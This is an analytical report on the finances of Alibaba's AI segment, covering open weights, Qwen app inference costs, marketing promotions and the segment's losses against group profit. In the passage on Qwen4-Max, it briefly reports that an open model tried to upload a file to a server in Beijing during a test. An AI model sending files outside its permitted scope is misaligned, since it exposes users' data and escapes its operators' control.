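The best evidence that open weights did not destroy paid demand is IT168's report of a twelvefold increase in token use for Qwen3.8-Max over Qwen3.7, whose flagship was closed. The increase doesn't show that open weights caused the growth, because Qwen3.8-Max was also a better model and demand for AI was growing quickly. IT168 also doesn't separate token use by paying customers from use by Alibaba's own applications.

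Cloud revenue is even harder to interpret. 程 reports that revenue from Alibaba's AI-related products rose from RMB12.4 billion in the June quarter to RMB17.9 billion in the September quarter, when the company published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. But growth in external cloud revenue had already been accelerating for nine quarters, and computing power was scarce throughout the industry. Alibaba has not reported how many cloud customers first came to it through an open model.

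Even without that number, we can estimate how much new business would pay for a training run. The US$33 million run in the example costs about RMB226 million. At the cloud segment's June-quarter profit margin of 11.6%, Alibaba would need about RMB1.95 billion of additional cloud revenue to recover it, or 5.5% of that quarter's external cloud revenue. It would need less if the new customers bought higher-margin products, and much more if the revenue also had to cover experiments and staff. The profit would probably appear in the cloud segment, so releasing open weights could pay for itself without reducing the AI segment's loss.

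Alibaba can also profit from open models without publishing its own, because Bailian can host competitors' models at margins similar to those on Qwen. On the August call, an executive offered a personal view that most of the short-term value in AI lies in chips and cloud infrastructure. The executive called selling access to language models a "short-term transitional approach" and expected AI companies eventually to earn more by delivering finished products and results. If so, Alibaba gives up relatively little by publishing a model, provided that enough of the resulting demand reaches its own cloud.

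Yet Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, so other cloud companies cannot offer the same model at a lower price without its permission. Alibaba charges US$1.50 per million input tokens and US$4.50 per million output tokens (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It plans to publish smaller models based on the same technology, which would let it keep attracting developers while charging for its best model. Revenue may not be the only reason for the change. Stan describes new safety measures in Qwen4-Max that followed scrutiny of earlier Qwen models, including a report by the AI company Cohere that an open model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test.

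## What it costs to run the Qwen app

Alibaba attributed the AI segment's larger loss to its investment in AI capabilities and the cost of inference for the Qwen app. Unlike the cost of training a model, the cost of inference grows with every request.

### The app and its users

The Qwen app's public beta opened in November 2025 and drew more than 10 million downloads in a week, according to Alibaba. At launch, the app could write research reports and help with programming. On 15 January 2026, Alibaba connected it to Taobao, Tmall, the meal and grocery service Taobao Instant Commerce, Amap, the travel site Fliggy and the payment service Alipay, so that users could have it order dinner or book a trip.

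A Chinese New Year promotion followed on 6 February. Alibaba's *Announcement of the December Quarter 2025 Results* (2026) reports more than 300 million monthly users in February across Qwen's consumer versions on all platforms. In October, Alibaba launched Qwen Go!, a cloud-based personal agent that attempts multi-step tasks across platforms. The launch came too late to affect the September quarter's costs. 饶 reports that the Qwen app covered more than 20 kinds of service by November.

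Many of the people who came for the New Year promotion did not stay. According to *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026), which uses figures from the data company Xsignal, the app had 72 million users in January, 322 million in February, between 170 million and 190 million in the following months, and more than 200 million in June.

The table compares Qwen with the rival apps Doubao, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Yuanbao, from the games and messaging company Tencent. The figures come from the data companies Xsignal and QuestMobile. QuestMobile's user counts appear in TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026).

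| Measure | Qwen | Doubao | Yuanbao |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monthly users, QuestMobile, first half of 2026 | 167 million | 382 million | |
| Monthly users, Xsignal, June 2026 | over 200 million | 528 million | under 100 million |
| Uses per user per month, QuestMobile, September 2026 | under 20 | 72.0 | 38.7 |

Xsignal's figure for Doubao includes its website, which may explain part of the gap between the two counts. Qwen is well behind Doubao in both counts and well ahead of Yuanbao in Xsignal's. But Qwen's users open it much less often, according to QuestMobile's autumn report.

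Alibaba did not give the number of daily users in its announcements for the December and June quarters, but QuestMobile's figures give a rough upper limit. If 167 million people each use the app fewer than 20 times a month, they use it fewer than 111 million times a day. The number of daily users can't be higher than that, and is probably a good deal lower, because some people open the app several times a day. The same calculation gives about 917 million uses a day for Doubao, more than eight times as many. The limit for Qwen would be too low if the app gained many users over the summer, because the calculation combines user numbers from the first half of the year with September's frequency of use.

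### How the model produces an answer

When someone sends a request, the app passes the model a prompt containing the question, the earlier conversation and instructions the user does not see. The model processes all the tokens in the prompt at roughly the same time, then writes the answer one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it.

A rule of thumb gives the amount of computation:

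computation = 2 × active parameters × tokens

Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third of the computation needed for training. Qwen3.8-Max has 95 billion active parameters, so it needs about 190 billion operations per token. A chip that completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as in the earlier training example, could process about 2,100 tokens a second. At US$2 per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost US$0.26, or about RMB1.8.

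Reading a long prompt can come fairly close to that cost. Writing the answer is less efficient, because the chip has to fetch the active parameters from its memory for every token. At one byte per parameter, that is 95 gigabytes per token. A chip that fetches 4,000 gigabytes a second could write only about 42 tokens a second for a single user. It would spend most of its time waiting for data, and a million tokens would cost about RMB90.

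Operators avoid most of this waste by batching, or handling many users' requests together. The chip fetches a set of parameters once and uses it to calculate the next token for everyone in the batch. In an ordinary model, a batch of 50 would bring the speed close to the 2,100 tokens a second that the chip's computing power allows. Qwen3.8-Max needs larger batches because its router picks different experts for different tokens. Fifty users may need hundreds of experts between them, so the chips have to fetch much more of the model.

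Memory also limits the size of a batch, because the chips have to store the inactive parameters too. They store intermediate results for each token of a conversation, so the model does not have to recalculate them at every step. Long conversations use more memory and leave room for fewer users, which raises the cost per token.

Finally, Alibaba needs enough chips for the busiest hour of the day. If average use is half the peak and the spare chips sit idle, each token costs twice as much as it would if all the chips were always in use. Alibaba also trains models and rents out computing, so it can probably use the spare chips for that at night.

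### Why agents use more tokens

A chat reply usually needs one pass through this process, while an agent may need many. If someone asks the app to find a birthday present for under RMB200 and have it delivered tomorrow, the model has to plan the search, query Taobao, read the results, compare a few products, check delivery times and prepare the order. After each action, it receives the result as text and decides what to do next.

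At each of these steps, the model processes the full record of the task so far. If the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 800, half written by the model and half returned by the shopping service, the prompts grow to 5,200 tokens by the fifth step and total 18,000. The model also writes 2,000 tokens over the five steps, so the whole task uses 20,000. A short chat reply might use 2,000, including the prompt.

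The total rises faster than the number of steps. Ten steps of the same size would take 60,000 tokens, three times as many as five steps.

Measurements from other companies also suggest a large difference, although not always tenfold. The American AI company Anthropic reported in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chats, and systems with several agents used about fifteen times as many. Those agents did research, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many tokens shopping agents use.

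### Two estimates of the quarterly bill

Alibaba has not published how many requests the Qwen app handles or how much each one costs. Two hypothetical cases illustrate how much the total bill could vary. Both assume 100 million daily users who each make five requests a day, or 45.5 billion requests in a 91-day quarter.

In the first case, every request is a simple chat that uses 2,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost RMB2, close to the RMB1.8 calculated above. Each request costs RMB0.004, and the quarterly bill is about RMB0.18 billion.

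In the second case, every request is an agent task that uses 20,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost RMB4, a figure that allows for memory delays and idle chips. Each request then costs RMB0.08, and the total bill is about RMB3.6 billion. This is 20 times the first bill because the app uses ten times as many tokens and each token costs twice as much.

The other rows in the table change one or more of these assumptions. Two use the list price of Qwen4-Max, about RMB10 per million input tokens and RMB31 per million output tokens. Their assumed usage is 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens for a chat, and 18,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens for an agent task.

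| Assumptions | Quarterly bill | Share of the June-quarter loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| All chats, RMB2 per million tokens | RMB0.18 billion | 1.3% |
| All agent tasks, RMB4 per million tokens | RMB3.6 billion | 26% |
| 90% chats and 10% agent tasks, at those prices | RMB0.53 billion | 3.8% |
| All agent tasks, RMB4, 222 million requests a day | RMB1.6 billion | 12% |
| All chats, Qwen4-Max list price | RMB1.4 billion | 10% |
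| All agent tasks, Qwen4-Max list price | RMB11.1 billion | 80% |

The number of tokens per request is the most important unknown. In the mixed case, agent tasks are a tenth of requests but account for more than two thirds of the cost. Alibaba has not reported what share of the app's requests are agent tasks.

The assumption of 500 million requests a day is probably high. QuestMobile's figures imply that people open the app fewer than 111 million times a day, so they would have to make at least 4.5 requests each time to reach 500 million. With two requests each time, the total would be at most 222 million a day, the number in the fourth row.

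The price to use depends on which model handles a request. In March, Alibaba described the app as "powered by our most advanced Qwen3.5 foundation model", which suggests that at least some requests went to an expensive model. But a list price normally includes the seller's profit, and Alibaba may charge its own app less.

The highest estimate is hard to reconcile with Alibaba's accounts. As estimated earlier, its cloud segment sold roughly RMB13 billion of services to the rest of the group in the June quarter. If the app alone had used RMB11.1 billion of that, very little would have been left for training Qwen and running Taobao, Amap and the other businesses.

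The second case would require 10 trillion tokens a day. By comparison, the consultancy Sinolytics (2026) put daily token consumption at more than 100 trillion in an overview of China's AI app market. Ten trillion is possible for one of the country's largest AI apps, but probably too high for one whose users open it fewer than 20 times a month.

The Qwen app's inference probably cost between a few hundred million and a few billion yuan in the June quarter. The app did not exist a year earlier, so all of that cost would count toward the increase in the loss. A cost of RMB3.6 billion would account for about a third of the RMB10.6 billion increase, and a cost of RMB0.18 billion for less than 2%. The lowest estimate is unlikely because Alibaba named inference as a main cause of the increase.

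The segment may include another consumer product with a large inference bill. Quark, Alibaba's assistant for search, study and working with files, also has about 200 million monthly users, according to 杜 and 罗. But Alibaba did not name Quark in its list of the segment's units or in its explanation of the loss.

### Why more free users mean a larger loss

An AI assistant usually has to calculate a new answer for each request, so its computing costs rise with use. A shopping site or social network costs a lot to build, but showing one more page costs almost nothing. Even a little advertising income from each new user can therefore raise profit, which is why most internet companies want as many free users as possible. Video services pay more for each extra viewer because they transmit more data, but they can send the same film to millions of people.

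A free user costs RMB1.82 a quarter in the first case above and RMB36 in the second. Each new user adds to the loss unless Alibaba earns at least that much from them. Better features can also increase the loss, because people use the app more often and give it harder tasks. Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Q2 Revenue Rises 9% Year-on-Year, Slightly Beating Expectations* (2026) likewise links higher inference costs to growth in user numbers and model capability.

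Some users may be profitable for Alibaba as a whole even if they add to the AI segment's loss. A free user who buys a present through the app can earn Taobao a commission of several yuan, far more than the RMB0.08 the request costs in the second case. Someone who asks for homework help every evening doesn't generate comparable revenue.

Subscriptions are a more direct way to pay for inference. At an illustrative price of RMB20 a month, one subscriber would cover the inference costs of 33 free users in the first case but fewer than two in the second. The actual numbers would be lower because subscribers also use computing, probably more than free users do.

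Other Chinese companies face the same problem. Zhu (2026), in *China's AI app market*, writes that rising costs are pushing AI apps towards charging users, and Sinolytics cites Doubao's move towards subscription tiers as an example. Kimi's developer cut back some consumer services after releasing the Kimi K3 model, so that paying users would get scarce computing capacity first. These limits reduce costs immediately, but they may also drive users to competitors.

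### What can make each answer cheaper

Alibaba can also lower the cost without charging users or turning them away, most simply by sending easy questions to a smaller model. Even if all 27 billion parameters of Qwen3.8-27B were active, it would need 54 billion operations per token, less than a third as many as Qwen3.8-Max. But it is hard to tell which questions are easy, and a poor answer may lead the user to ask again.

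Caching helps most with agents. In the five-step shopping task, 12,800 of the 18,000 input tokens are repeats from earlier steps. If the system keeps the intermediate results, it does not have to process those tokens again. If a repeated token then costs a tenth as much as a new one, the task would cost the same as about 8,500 ordinary tokens instead of 20,000, a saving of 58%. But keeping the results uses memory, so the system may have to delete them if the user takes a long time to reply.

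More efficient models and chips would reduce the cost of every request. Qwen4-Max has fewer active parameters, which cuts the computation per token by 25% in both inference and training. Alibaba's T-Head chips may also help. Eddie Wu said in August that a cluster of the Zhenwu M890 could efficiently run models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Statementdog's transcript. 王 reports that the next chip, the V900, should have three times the M890's computing power, and that Alibaba expects to begin mass production in the first quarter of 2027.

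The speed of writing an answer often depends more on memory speed than on computing power, and the new chip may be more expensive, so tripling the computing power does not necessarily cut the cost to a third.

The price of a given level of AI ability can fall quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compared models that matched GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on a test of general knowledge. The lowest price fell from US$20 per million tokens in November 2022 to US$0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year across several tests, with a median of 50.

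These studies track the price of matching an old model's performance, but app users expect the latest model. If the price per token halves while the average request grows from 2,000 tokens to 20,000, the average request costs five times as much.

Prices in China had been falling, but iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026) describes increases across almost the whole market for access to models in April 2026, while DeepSeek cut its prices. Because computing is scarce, sellers can charge more even as the cost of producing a token falls. The increases meant that Alibaba gave up more potential income whenever it used a chip to serve a free user instead of a paying cloud customer, but they don't show that running the Qwen app became less efficient.

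### Who pays for the promotions

Alibaba spent heavily to attract people to the app in early 2026. Its New Year campaign offered free food, drink and entertainment, and people placed 10 million orders for free milk tea in the first nine hours. Social Agent's *2026年春节AI应用福利活动与营销策略深度分析报告* (2026) gives a budget of RMB3 billion for the campaign, compared with RMB1 billion for Yuanbao's. The report is labelled as AI-generated, so its figures are less reliable than those in Alibaba's accounts.

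If the RMB3 billion figure is right, that money would pay for about four years of inference in the all-chat case, but less than three months in the all-agent case. Xsignal counted 250 million more users in February than in January, which works out at RMB12 each. In the following months, the app had only about 100 million to 120 million more users than in January, which raises the cost to about RMB25 to RMB30 per additional user who stayed. Some of them would probably have joined without a free drink.

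The campaign took place in the March quarter, when Alibaba still reported the app under its "All others" segment. That segment lost RMB21.2 billion, up from RMB9.8 billion in the previous quarter, but it included many other businesses, so the increase does not measure the cost of Qwen's marketing. But Alibaba named "user acquisition of Qwen app" as one reason for the fall in the group's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure.

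At least some of the app's marketing counts towards the AI segment's loss. On the August call, Toby Xu said the loss had "significantly narrowed" from the previous quarter because Alibaba had reduced marketing expenses for the app. He also expected more efficient marketing to reduce the loss further, so the segment was probably still spending a substantial amount on marketing in the June quarter.

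Alibaba has not said which segment it charges for free orders made with Qwen vouchers. When someone uses a voucher to order milk tea, the order goes through Taobao Instant Commerce, which belongs to the e-commerce segment. Alibaba could charge the voucher to the AI segment as a cost of attracting users, or to e-commerce as a discount on the order. In explaining the March quarter's cash flow, it listed user acquisition for Qwen separately from investment in its delivery business, which suggests that it treats the two as different kinds of spending. Vouchers issued to promote the app probably count towards the AI segment's costs, but this is an inference from one sentence about the whole group's cash.

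Alibaba does not publish how the AI segment's costs divide between training, inference and marketing. Its June-quarter announcement breaks down costs by function only for the whole group. Group sales and marketing expenses fell by RMB5.6 billion from a year earlier, to RMB47.6 billion, partly because Alibaba had begun to deduct some merchant subsidies from revenue instead of recording them as marketing, and partly because it spent more efficiently on Taobao Instant Commerce. Even an extra RMB1 billion of advertising for the Qwen app would not be visible in that total.

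## What the AI segment earns and how its loss has moved

The AI segment had revenue of RMB3,338 million in the June quarter of 2026 and RMB4,435 million in the September quarter. Alibaba does not break this revenue down by product. The best-known products, the Qwen app and QwenWork, probably account for less than half of it, since the segment already had revenue of RMB2,882 million in the June quarter of 2025, before either existed.

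The older revenue most likely came from consumer products that Alibaba later grouped with Qwen. Quark, its search and study assistant, is the obvious candidate, if it belongs to the segment. Some of the revenue may also have come from other parts of Alibaba, since a segment's revenue includes internal sales. If the cloud segment pays the labs a fee for using Qwen models, that fee counts. Alibaba reports how fast the cloud segment's sales to outside customers are growing, but gives no such figure for the AI segment.

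If the older business earned as much in 2026 as a year earlier, the new products earned RMB456 million in the June quarter and about RMB1.5 billion in the September quarter. If it shrank by 10%, they earned about RMB0.7 billion and RMB1.8 billion.

### Workplace agents and subscriptions

Alibaba attributed the September quarter's 51% revenue growth mainly to demand for AI agent products. Revenue was well above the forecast of RMB3.52 billion, or about 20% growth, cited in *股价巨震，阿里业绩出炉，AI、算力业务爆发* (Securities Times, 2026).

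QwenWork is the segment's main agent for businesses. Alibaba launched it in August, so it can have earned little or nothing in the June quarter. 程 reports that it helps companies combine internal documents and meeting records, and that version 2.0 extends it from individual users to teams. In October, Alibaba added an edition for online merchants that connects to their Taobao and Tmall data. *阿里巴巴电话会* (卜, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu said on the November earnings call that the share of e-commerce users who pay was still rising. Wu did not give the share or the number of users, so readers can't tell from his remark how large the business is.

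Merchants may be hard to persuade. Several told 饶 that the AI tools on Alibaba's platforms had fallen short of their expectations. Generated product images could be distorted, and some functions cost extra.

Alibaba has reported that a different agent, its cross-border trade tool Accio, had 100,000 paying businesses by November, twice as many as a quarter earlier. Alibaba reports on Accio with its wholesale business, so those customers probably add nothing to the AI segment's revenue.

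The Qwen app also began selling subscriptions in August. At a hypothetical price of RMB20 a month, with every subscriber paying for two months of the September quarter, the segment would have needed 27 million subscribers to produce the whole RMB1,097 million rise in its revenue from the June quarter. That is about one in six of the app's monthly users, by QuestMobile's count for the first half of the year, which is implausible for a new subscription. QwenWork would have needed about 5.5 million paid seats to produce the same amount over two months at RMB100 per worker per month, which is also a hypothetical price.

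Both numbers are high for products in their first two months, so something else probably contributed. Wukong, the workplace agent Alibaba was promoting in May, may have contributed if it belongs to the segment. The older consumer products may also have grown.

### Where the income from AI shopping goes

The Qwen app could also make money from what people buy through it, but most of that income probably appears in other segments. Merchants on Taobao and Tmall pay Alibaba commissions and advertising fees, which it reports as customer management revenue within e-commerce. *阿里三季度财报* (凤凰网财经, 2026) puts this revenue at RMB75,033 million for the September quarter, about 17 times the AI segment's revenue. Income from a taxi booked through Amap would appear in the "All others" segment, which includes Amap.

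Some purchases made through the app could worsen the group's result. Meal orders go to Taobao Instant Commerce, part of a quick-delivery business that was still losing around RMB10 billion a quarter, by 王's estimate. An extra order might reduce that loss by keeping couriers busier, or add to it if the order needs a subsidy.

The e-commerce results do not show a large contribution from Qwen. Customer management revenue fell 5% in the September quarter, but rose 1% after adjusting for merchant subsidies that Alibaba now deducts from revenue. Alibaba (2026) credited quick delivery with bringing more active shoppers to Taobao and raising this revenue in the June quarter, but did not credit the Qwen app. The app may still have brought in sales that are too small to see in the total, or sales that Taobao would have made anyway.

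### What the 250 million figure counts

Alibaba said in August that 250 million users have had "their first AI-driven shopping experience" through the app since its launch. This is the company's main evidence that people shop with the app.

The number counts everyone who has tried the feature at least once, so it can only rise. It presumably still includes people who ordered a free milk tea in February and never came back. Xsignal put the app's monthly users in June at a little over 200 million, which is lower than this number, so tens of millions of the people who had tried AI shopping by August had probably stopped opening the app every month.

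"Shopping" also covers more than e-commerce, because Alibaba's wording is "e-commerce and other services". "Experience" could mean that the person completed a purchase, paid for it or only asked the app to compare products. The 250 million people are not all new customers for Alibaba, since many of them must already have used Taobao. 饶 likewise writes that the experience, the rate of completed tasks and the actual sales all still need to be verified.

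Repeat use matters more than first use. Suppose Taobao earns RMB3 from each purchase. If all 250 million people bought one thing, Taobao would earn RMB750 million in total, which is 5% of the AI segment's loss in the June quarter and 1% of one quarter's customer management revenue. If only 50 million of them bought something twice a month, Taobao would earn RMB900 million every quarter. Alibaba's gain would be smaller in both cases, because some of these people would have bought the same things without the app.

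The figure shows that Alibaba can get a very large number of people to try an AI feature. To show that the feature is worth its cost, Alibaba would need to publish figures on repeat orders, or on sales that would not have happened without the feature. Wu did not update the shopping figure in the opening remarks on the November call.

### Revenue, costs and losses over six quarters

The table shows the segment's results in millions of renminbi. Implied costs are revenue plus the loss. The September 2025 revenue is approximate because it is calculated from the 2026 figure and the 51% growth rate.

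| Quarter | Revenue | Loss | Implied costs | Loss per yuan of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| June 2025 | 2,882 | 3,224 | 6,106 | 1.1 |
| September 2025 | about 2,940 | 3,435 | about 6,370 | 1.2 |
| December 2025 | no recast figure found | no recast figure found | | |
| March 2026 | no recast figure found | no recast figure found | | |
| June 2026 | 3,338 | 13,861 | 17,199 | 4.2 |
| September 2026 | 4,435 | 10,503 | 14,938 | 2.4 |

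Between the June quarters of 2025 and 2026, costs increased 2.8-fold and the loss 4.3-fold. If revenue had grown as fast as costs, it would have reached RMB8.1 billion and the loss would have been RMB9.1 billion. Slow revenue growth accounts for about RMB4.8 billion of the June 2026 quarter's loss.

By the September quarter, the gap between the two multiples had narrowed. Costs were 2.3 times their level a year earlier, revenue was 1.5 times and the loss was 3.1 times.

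The segment lost RMB24.4 billion over the two quarters of 2026 combined, compared with RMB6.7 billion in the same months of 2025. Its costs rose from about RMB12.5 billion to RMB32.1 billion. Combining the quarters reduces the effect of a marketing campaign or training run that falls just before or after the end of June.

### The loss probably peaked in the March quarter

The loss of RMB13.9 billion (US$2 billion) was probably not the segment's largest, which is why the missing quarters matter. In Statementdog's transcript of the August call, Toby Xu described it as significantly smaller than the previous quarter's, so the AI businesses must have lost considerably more in the March quarter of 2026.

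The only published profit figure that covers Qwen and Alibaba's AI applications in the December and March quarters is the result for "All others", which lost RMB9.8 billion in the first quarter and RMB21.2 billion in the second. The Qwen app opened to the public during the December quarter, and the New Year promotion took place in the March quarter.

In the June quarter of 2026, the AI segment and the businesses that remained in All others together lost RMB17.2 billion, 81% of it from the AI segment. At the same share, AI losses would have been about RMB7.9 billion in the December quarter and RMB17 billion in the March quarter.

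These estimates are rough because All others then also included Freshippo and more of Cainiao, whose results changed from quarter to quarter. The AI businesses' share of the combined loss isn't stable either. In the June quarter of 2025, the businesses that now make up All others earned a profit of RMB687 million, so the AI businesses lost more than the combined total. In the March quarter of 2026, the AI businesses lost the full RMB21.2 billion if the other businesses in the old segment broke even, and more if those businesses made a profit.

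Despite this uncertainty, Xu's remark makes clear that the loss was already falling from quarter to quarter when the August headlines reported that it had more than quadrupled from a year earlier.

### Why the loss narrowed in the September quarter

The loss fell by another RMB3,358 million between the June and September quarters. Revenue rose by RMB1,097 million, or 33%, and costs fell by RMB2,261 million, or 13%. Lower costs account for about two thirds of the improvement.

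This split probably understates the savings, because new sales usually bring new costs. When a company uses QwenWork, Alibaba has to run a model for it. If half of the additional revenue went to computation and support for the new customers, the segment must have cut its other costs by about RMB2.8 billion for total costs to fall by RMB2.3 billion.

Alibaba compares its September quarter result with the same quarter of 2025, when the loss was much smaller, so its explanation does not account for the fall in costs. It attributes the larger loss to investment in AI capabilities and inference for the Qwen app, the same two causes it gave for the June quarter.

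The closest available explanation is Xu's forecast in August that the loss would narrow "over the coming quarters" as model training and marketing for the Qwen app became more efficient. The September result fits that forecast but does not show how much of the reduction came from training and how much from marketing. Spending on training can also fall simply because a large run has ended, and part of the reduction could come from a lower internal price for computing, which would not save the group any money.

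Lower marketing spending is a likely cause, judging by 王's account of Alibaba's strategy. Early in 2026, the company spent aggressively on the Qwen app, hoping to make it people's main way of using AI. In spring, it shifted to selling tokens, and then concentrated on a few valuable uses, including office work and models that handle images and sound. A company that is no longer trying to win users whatever the expense can cut its advertising quickly, and the saving lasts as long as it keeps to that decision.

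### Whether the lower costs will last

Xu's forecast covered several quarters but included no target for the loss and no date for a profit. 信報's *9988業績丨阿里巴巴第二季經調整盈利增92%* reported that, with the September results, Xu said Alibaba would invest in AI "prudently" according to market conditions and pay attention to its return on capital. That statement concerns the whole group's investment in AI and is not a commitment to reduce the cost of the labs or the Qwen app.

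Cheaper computing could reduce the AI segment's loss. Wu said in November that Qwen was already training its next models on T-Head chips, and that designing chips and models together would keep lowering the cost of each unit of computing. The AI segment would benefit only if the cloud segment passed on the saving and the labs did not spend it on larger models. The labs might spend it that way, since Alibaba plans models with up to 10 trillion parameters.

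Running costs are also likely to rise as Alibaba's agents do more, beginning with Qwen Go! in the December quarter. Wu said that Apple would launch Apple Intelligence for Chinese users in December with Qwen deeply integrated. Wu did not say what Apple pays, who runs the models or which segment records the income, so the launch could help or hurt the AI segment.

Alibaba can cut marketing faster than any other cost, but it can also restore it most easily. Qwen still has far fewer users than Doubao, and ByteDance or Tencent could start another round of giveaways. Chinese New Year falls in early February 2027, so the March quarter's results will show whether Alibaba is willing to let its rivals outspend it over the holiday.

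## How much of the fall in group profit the AI loss explains

Alibaba's income from operations fell 57% in the same quarter that the AI segment's loss more than quadrupled. The increase in the AI loss accounts for about half of the fall. Most of the rest came from a write-down of past acquisitions and a European fine, neither of which has any apparent connection to Qwen.

### The fall, line by line

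Income from operations fell by RMB19,827 million. The table breaks down the fall, in millions of renminbi, using Alibaba's segment results and the items it deducts from adjusted EBITA.

| Item | June quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | Effect on profit | Share of the fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI segment | −3,224 | −13,861 | −10,637 | 54% |
| All others | 687 | −3,343 | −4,030 | 20% |
| Cloud segment | 2,419 | 5,628 | +3,209 | −16% |
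| E-commerce | 39,988 | 39,749 | −239 | 1% |
| Unallocated costs and eliminations | −1,026 | −844 | +182 | −1% |
| Share-based pay and amortization | −4,001 | −3,627 | +374 | −2% |
| Goodwill impairment and other items | 145 | −8,541 | −8,686 | 44% |
| Income from operations | 34,988 | 15,161 | −19,827 | 100% |

The effects add up exactly to the reported fall. A negative share means that the item improved and made the fall smaller.

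If the AI loss had stayed at its 2025 level and everything else had been as reported, income from operations would have fallen 26% to RMB25,798 million. If the AI loss had grown as it did but goodwill impairment and other items had not changed, income from operations would have fallen 32%.

Adjusted EBITA, which leaves out the goodwill impairment and the fine, fell by 30%, or RMB11,515 million. The increase in the AI loss equals 92% of that fall, compared with about half of the fall in operating profit.

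### The goodwill impairment and the European fine

In the June quarter, Alibaba wrote off RMB4,458 million of goodwill from past acquisitions in the "All others" segment. This reduced profit but used no cash, because Alibaba had already paid for the businesses. The company did not name the businesses or explain why their value had fallen. The AI labs and the Qwen app had moved to their own segment by then, so the write-down is probably unrelated to them. It was small compared with the RMB247 billion of goodwill that the group held at the end of March.

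The other large item was a provision for a fine on AliExpress, Alibaba's international marketplace. On 20 July 2026, the European Commission fined AliExpress EUR550 million (US$629 million) for doing too little to stop the sale of illegal goods, including unsafe toys, dangerous cosmetics and counterfeit clothing, according to Corder's *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (2026). AliExpress has 193 million users in the European Union, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU fines AliExpress US$630 million over illegal products* (2026).

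The Commission imposed the fine under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large online platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal products. It was the largest fine yet under the law, nearly three times the EUR200 million that Temu, another online marketplace, was fined for similar breaches. The fine covered AliExpress's conduct until at least June 2025. AliExpress called it "disproportionate" and said it was considering its options. If an appeal reduced the fine, Alibaba could reverse part of the provision, which would raise its operating profit in a later quarter.

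The Commission announced the fine three weeks after the June quarter ended, but Alibaba counted it in that quarter. US accounting rules generally require this when the cause of a loss predates the end of the quarter and the company learns the size of the loss before publishing its accounts.

The fine is about RMB4.3 billion at the exchange rate Alibaba used in its results. The fine and the goodwill write-down add up to slightly more than the RMB8,541 million that Alibaba deducted for goodwill impairment and other items. Small gains elsewhere or a different exchange rate could explain the difference.

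The e-commerce segment's adjusted EBITA excludes the fine, although AliExpress belongs to that segment. If Alibaba had included it, the segment's profit would have fallen by about 11% instead of 1%.

Alibaba had similar charges in the December quarter of 2025, when it reported adjusted EBITA of RMB23,397 million but income from operations of only RMB10,645 million. The difference of RMB12,752 million was slightly larger than in the June quarter of 2026.

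### Other ways to calculate the AI share

The 54% figure is the increase in the AI loss as a share of the net fall in profit. The items that reduced profit add up to RMB23,592 million, or 119% of the net fall, because gains elsewhere offset part of that total. Other reasonable comparisons give quite different shares.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---:|
| AI segment, as a share of the net fall | 54% |
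| AI segment, as a share of all the items that reduced profit | 45% |
| AI and cloud segments combined, as a share of the net fall | 37% |
| AI segment and All others combined, as a share of the net fall | 74% |

The first figure best measures how much smaller the fall would have been if the AI loss had not grown. The second is better for ranking the causes, since it doesn't depend on how well the rest of the company did. If the cloud segment had earned RMB5 billion more, the net fall would have been smaller and the AI segment's share of it would have risen to 72%, even with the same AI loss.

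Combining the AI and cloud segments cancels out what one charges the other for computing. But 37% is probably too low a measure of AI's effect, because the cloud segment also profits from products unrelated to AI.

The 74% figure is right only if the entire decline in the "All others" segment came from AI spending. Alibaba did not say which technology businesses it had invested more in. Some of the money may have gone to AI, for example at Amap, but the segment also includes health care, film and games, so 74% is almost certainly too high.

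The AI segment's 54% also excludes AI spending in segments whose results held steady or improved. In e-commerce, savings offset most of the increase in technology spending, and the cloud segment increased its profit even though it also spent more on technology.

Depreciation and related property costs across the group rose by RMB4,923 million, equal to a quarter of the fall in operating profit. Much of the increase probably came from AI servers, but adding it to the AI segment's share would count it twice because the segment results already include it.

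### Why net income fell by 75%

Net income fell by RMB31,938 million, much more than operating profit. The table shows the additional causes in millions of renminbi.

| Item | June quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | Effect on net income |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Income from operations | 34,988 | 15,161 | −19,827 |
| Interest and investment income | 17,376 | 9,004 | −8,372 |
| Income tax | −8,865 | −12,798 | −3,933 |
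| Interest expense, other income and results of partly owned companies | −1,117 | −923 | +194 |
| Net income | 42,382 | 10,444 | −31,938 |

The increase in the AI loss equals a third of the fall in net income, before any tax effect. KrASIA, a business news site, also noted that AI spending alone did not account for the decline.

Alibaba's gains from selling stakes in other companies and from changes in the value of its holdings fell by RMB7,764 million, from RMB13,128 million in the June quarter of 2025 to RMB5,364 million in the June quarter of 2026.

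The tax bill rose by 44% even though income before tax fell by more than half. Tax was 57% of that income, up from 18% a year earlier. Companies usually can't deduct goodwill write-downs or fines from their taxable income, which explains some of the increase. But even with both charges added back, tax would have been about 41% of income. Alibaba did not explain the higher rate, but some of its subsidiaries may have made losses that it could not yet set against profits elsewhere in the group. If the AI labs were among them, AI spending also contributed to the higher rate.

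Investment gains can also raise net income even as the business earns less. In the March quarter of 2026, when the AI loss was probably at its largest, Alibaba reported that net income had risen 96% to RMB23,502 million, mainly because of changes in the value of its investments and a loss on disposals that had lowered the previous year's result. Net income excluding such items fell from RMB29,847 million to RMB86 million. On the same basis, it fell 38% in the June quarter.

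### How profit rose 443% while the AI segment lost more

Income from operations rose 443% to RMB29,116 million in the September quarter of 2026, 陈 reports, although the AI segment lost about three times as much as a year earlier. The table shows where the increase came from, in millions of renminbi. Several 2025 figures are approximate because they are calculated from the 2026 results and their growth rates.

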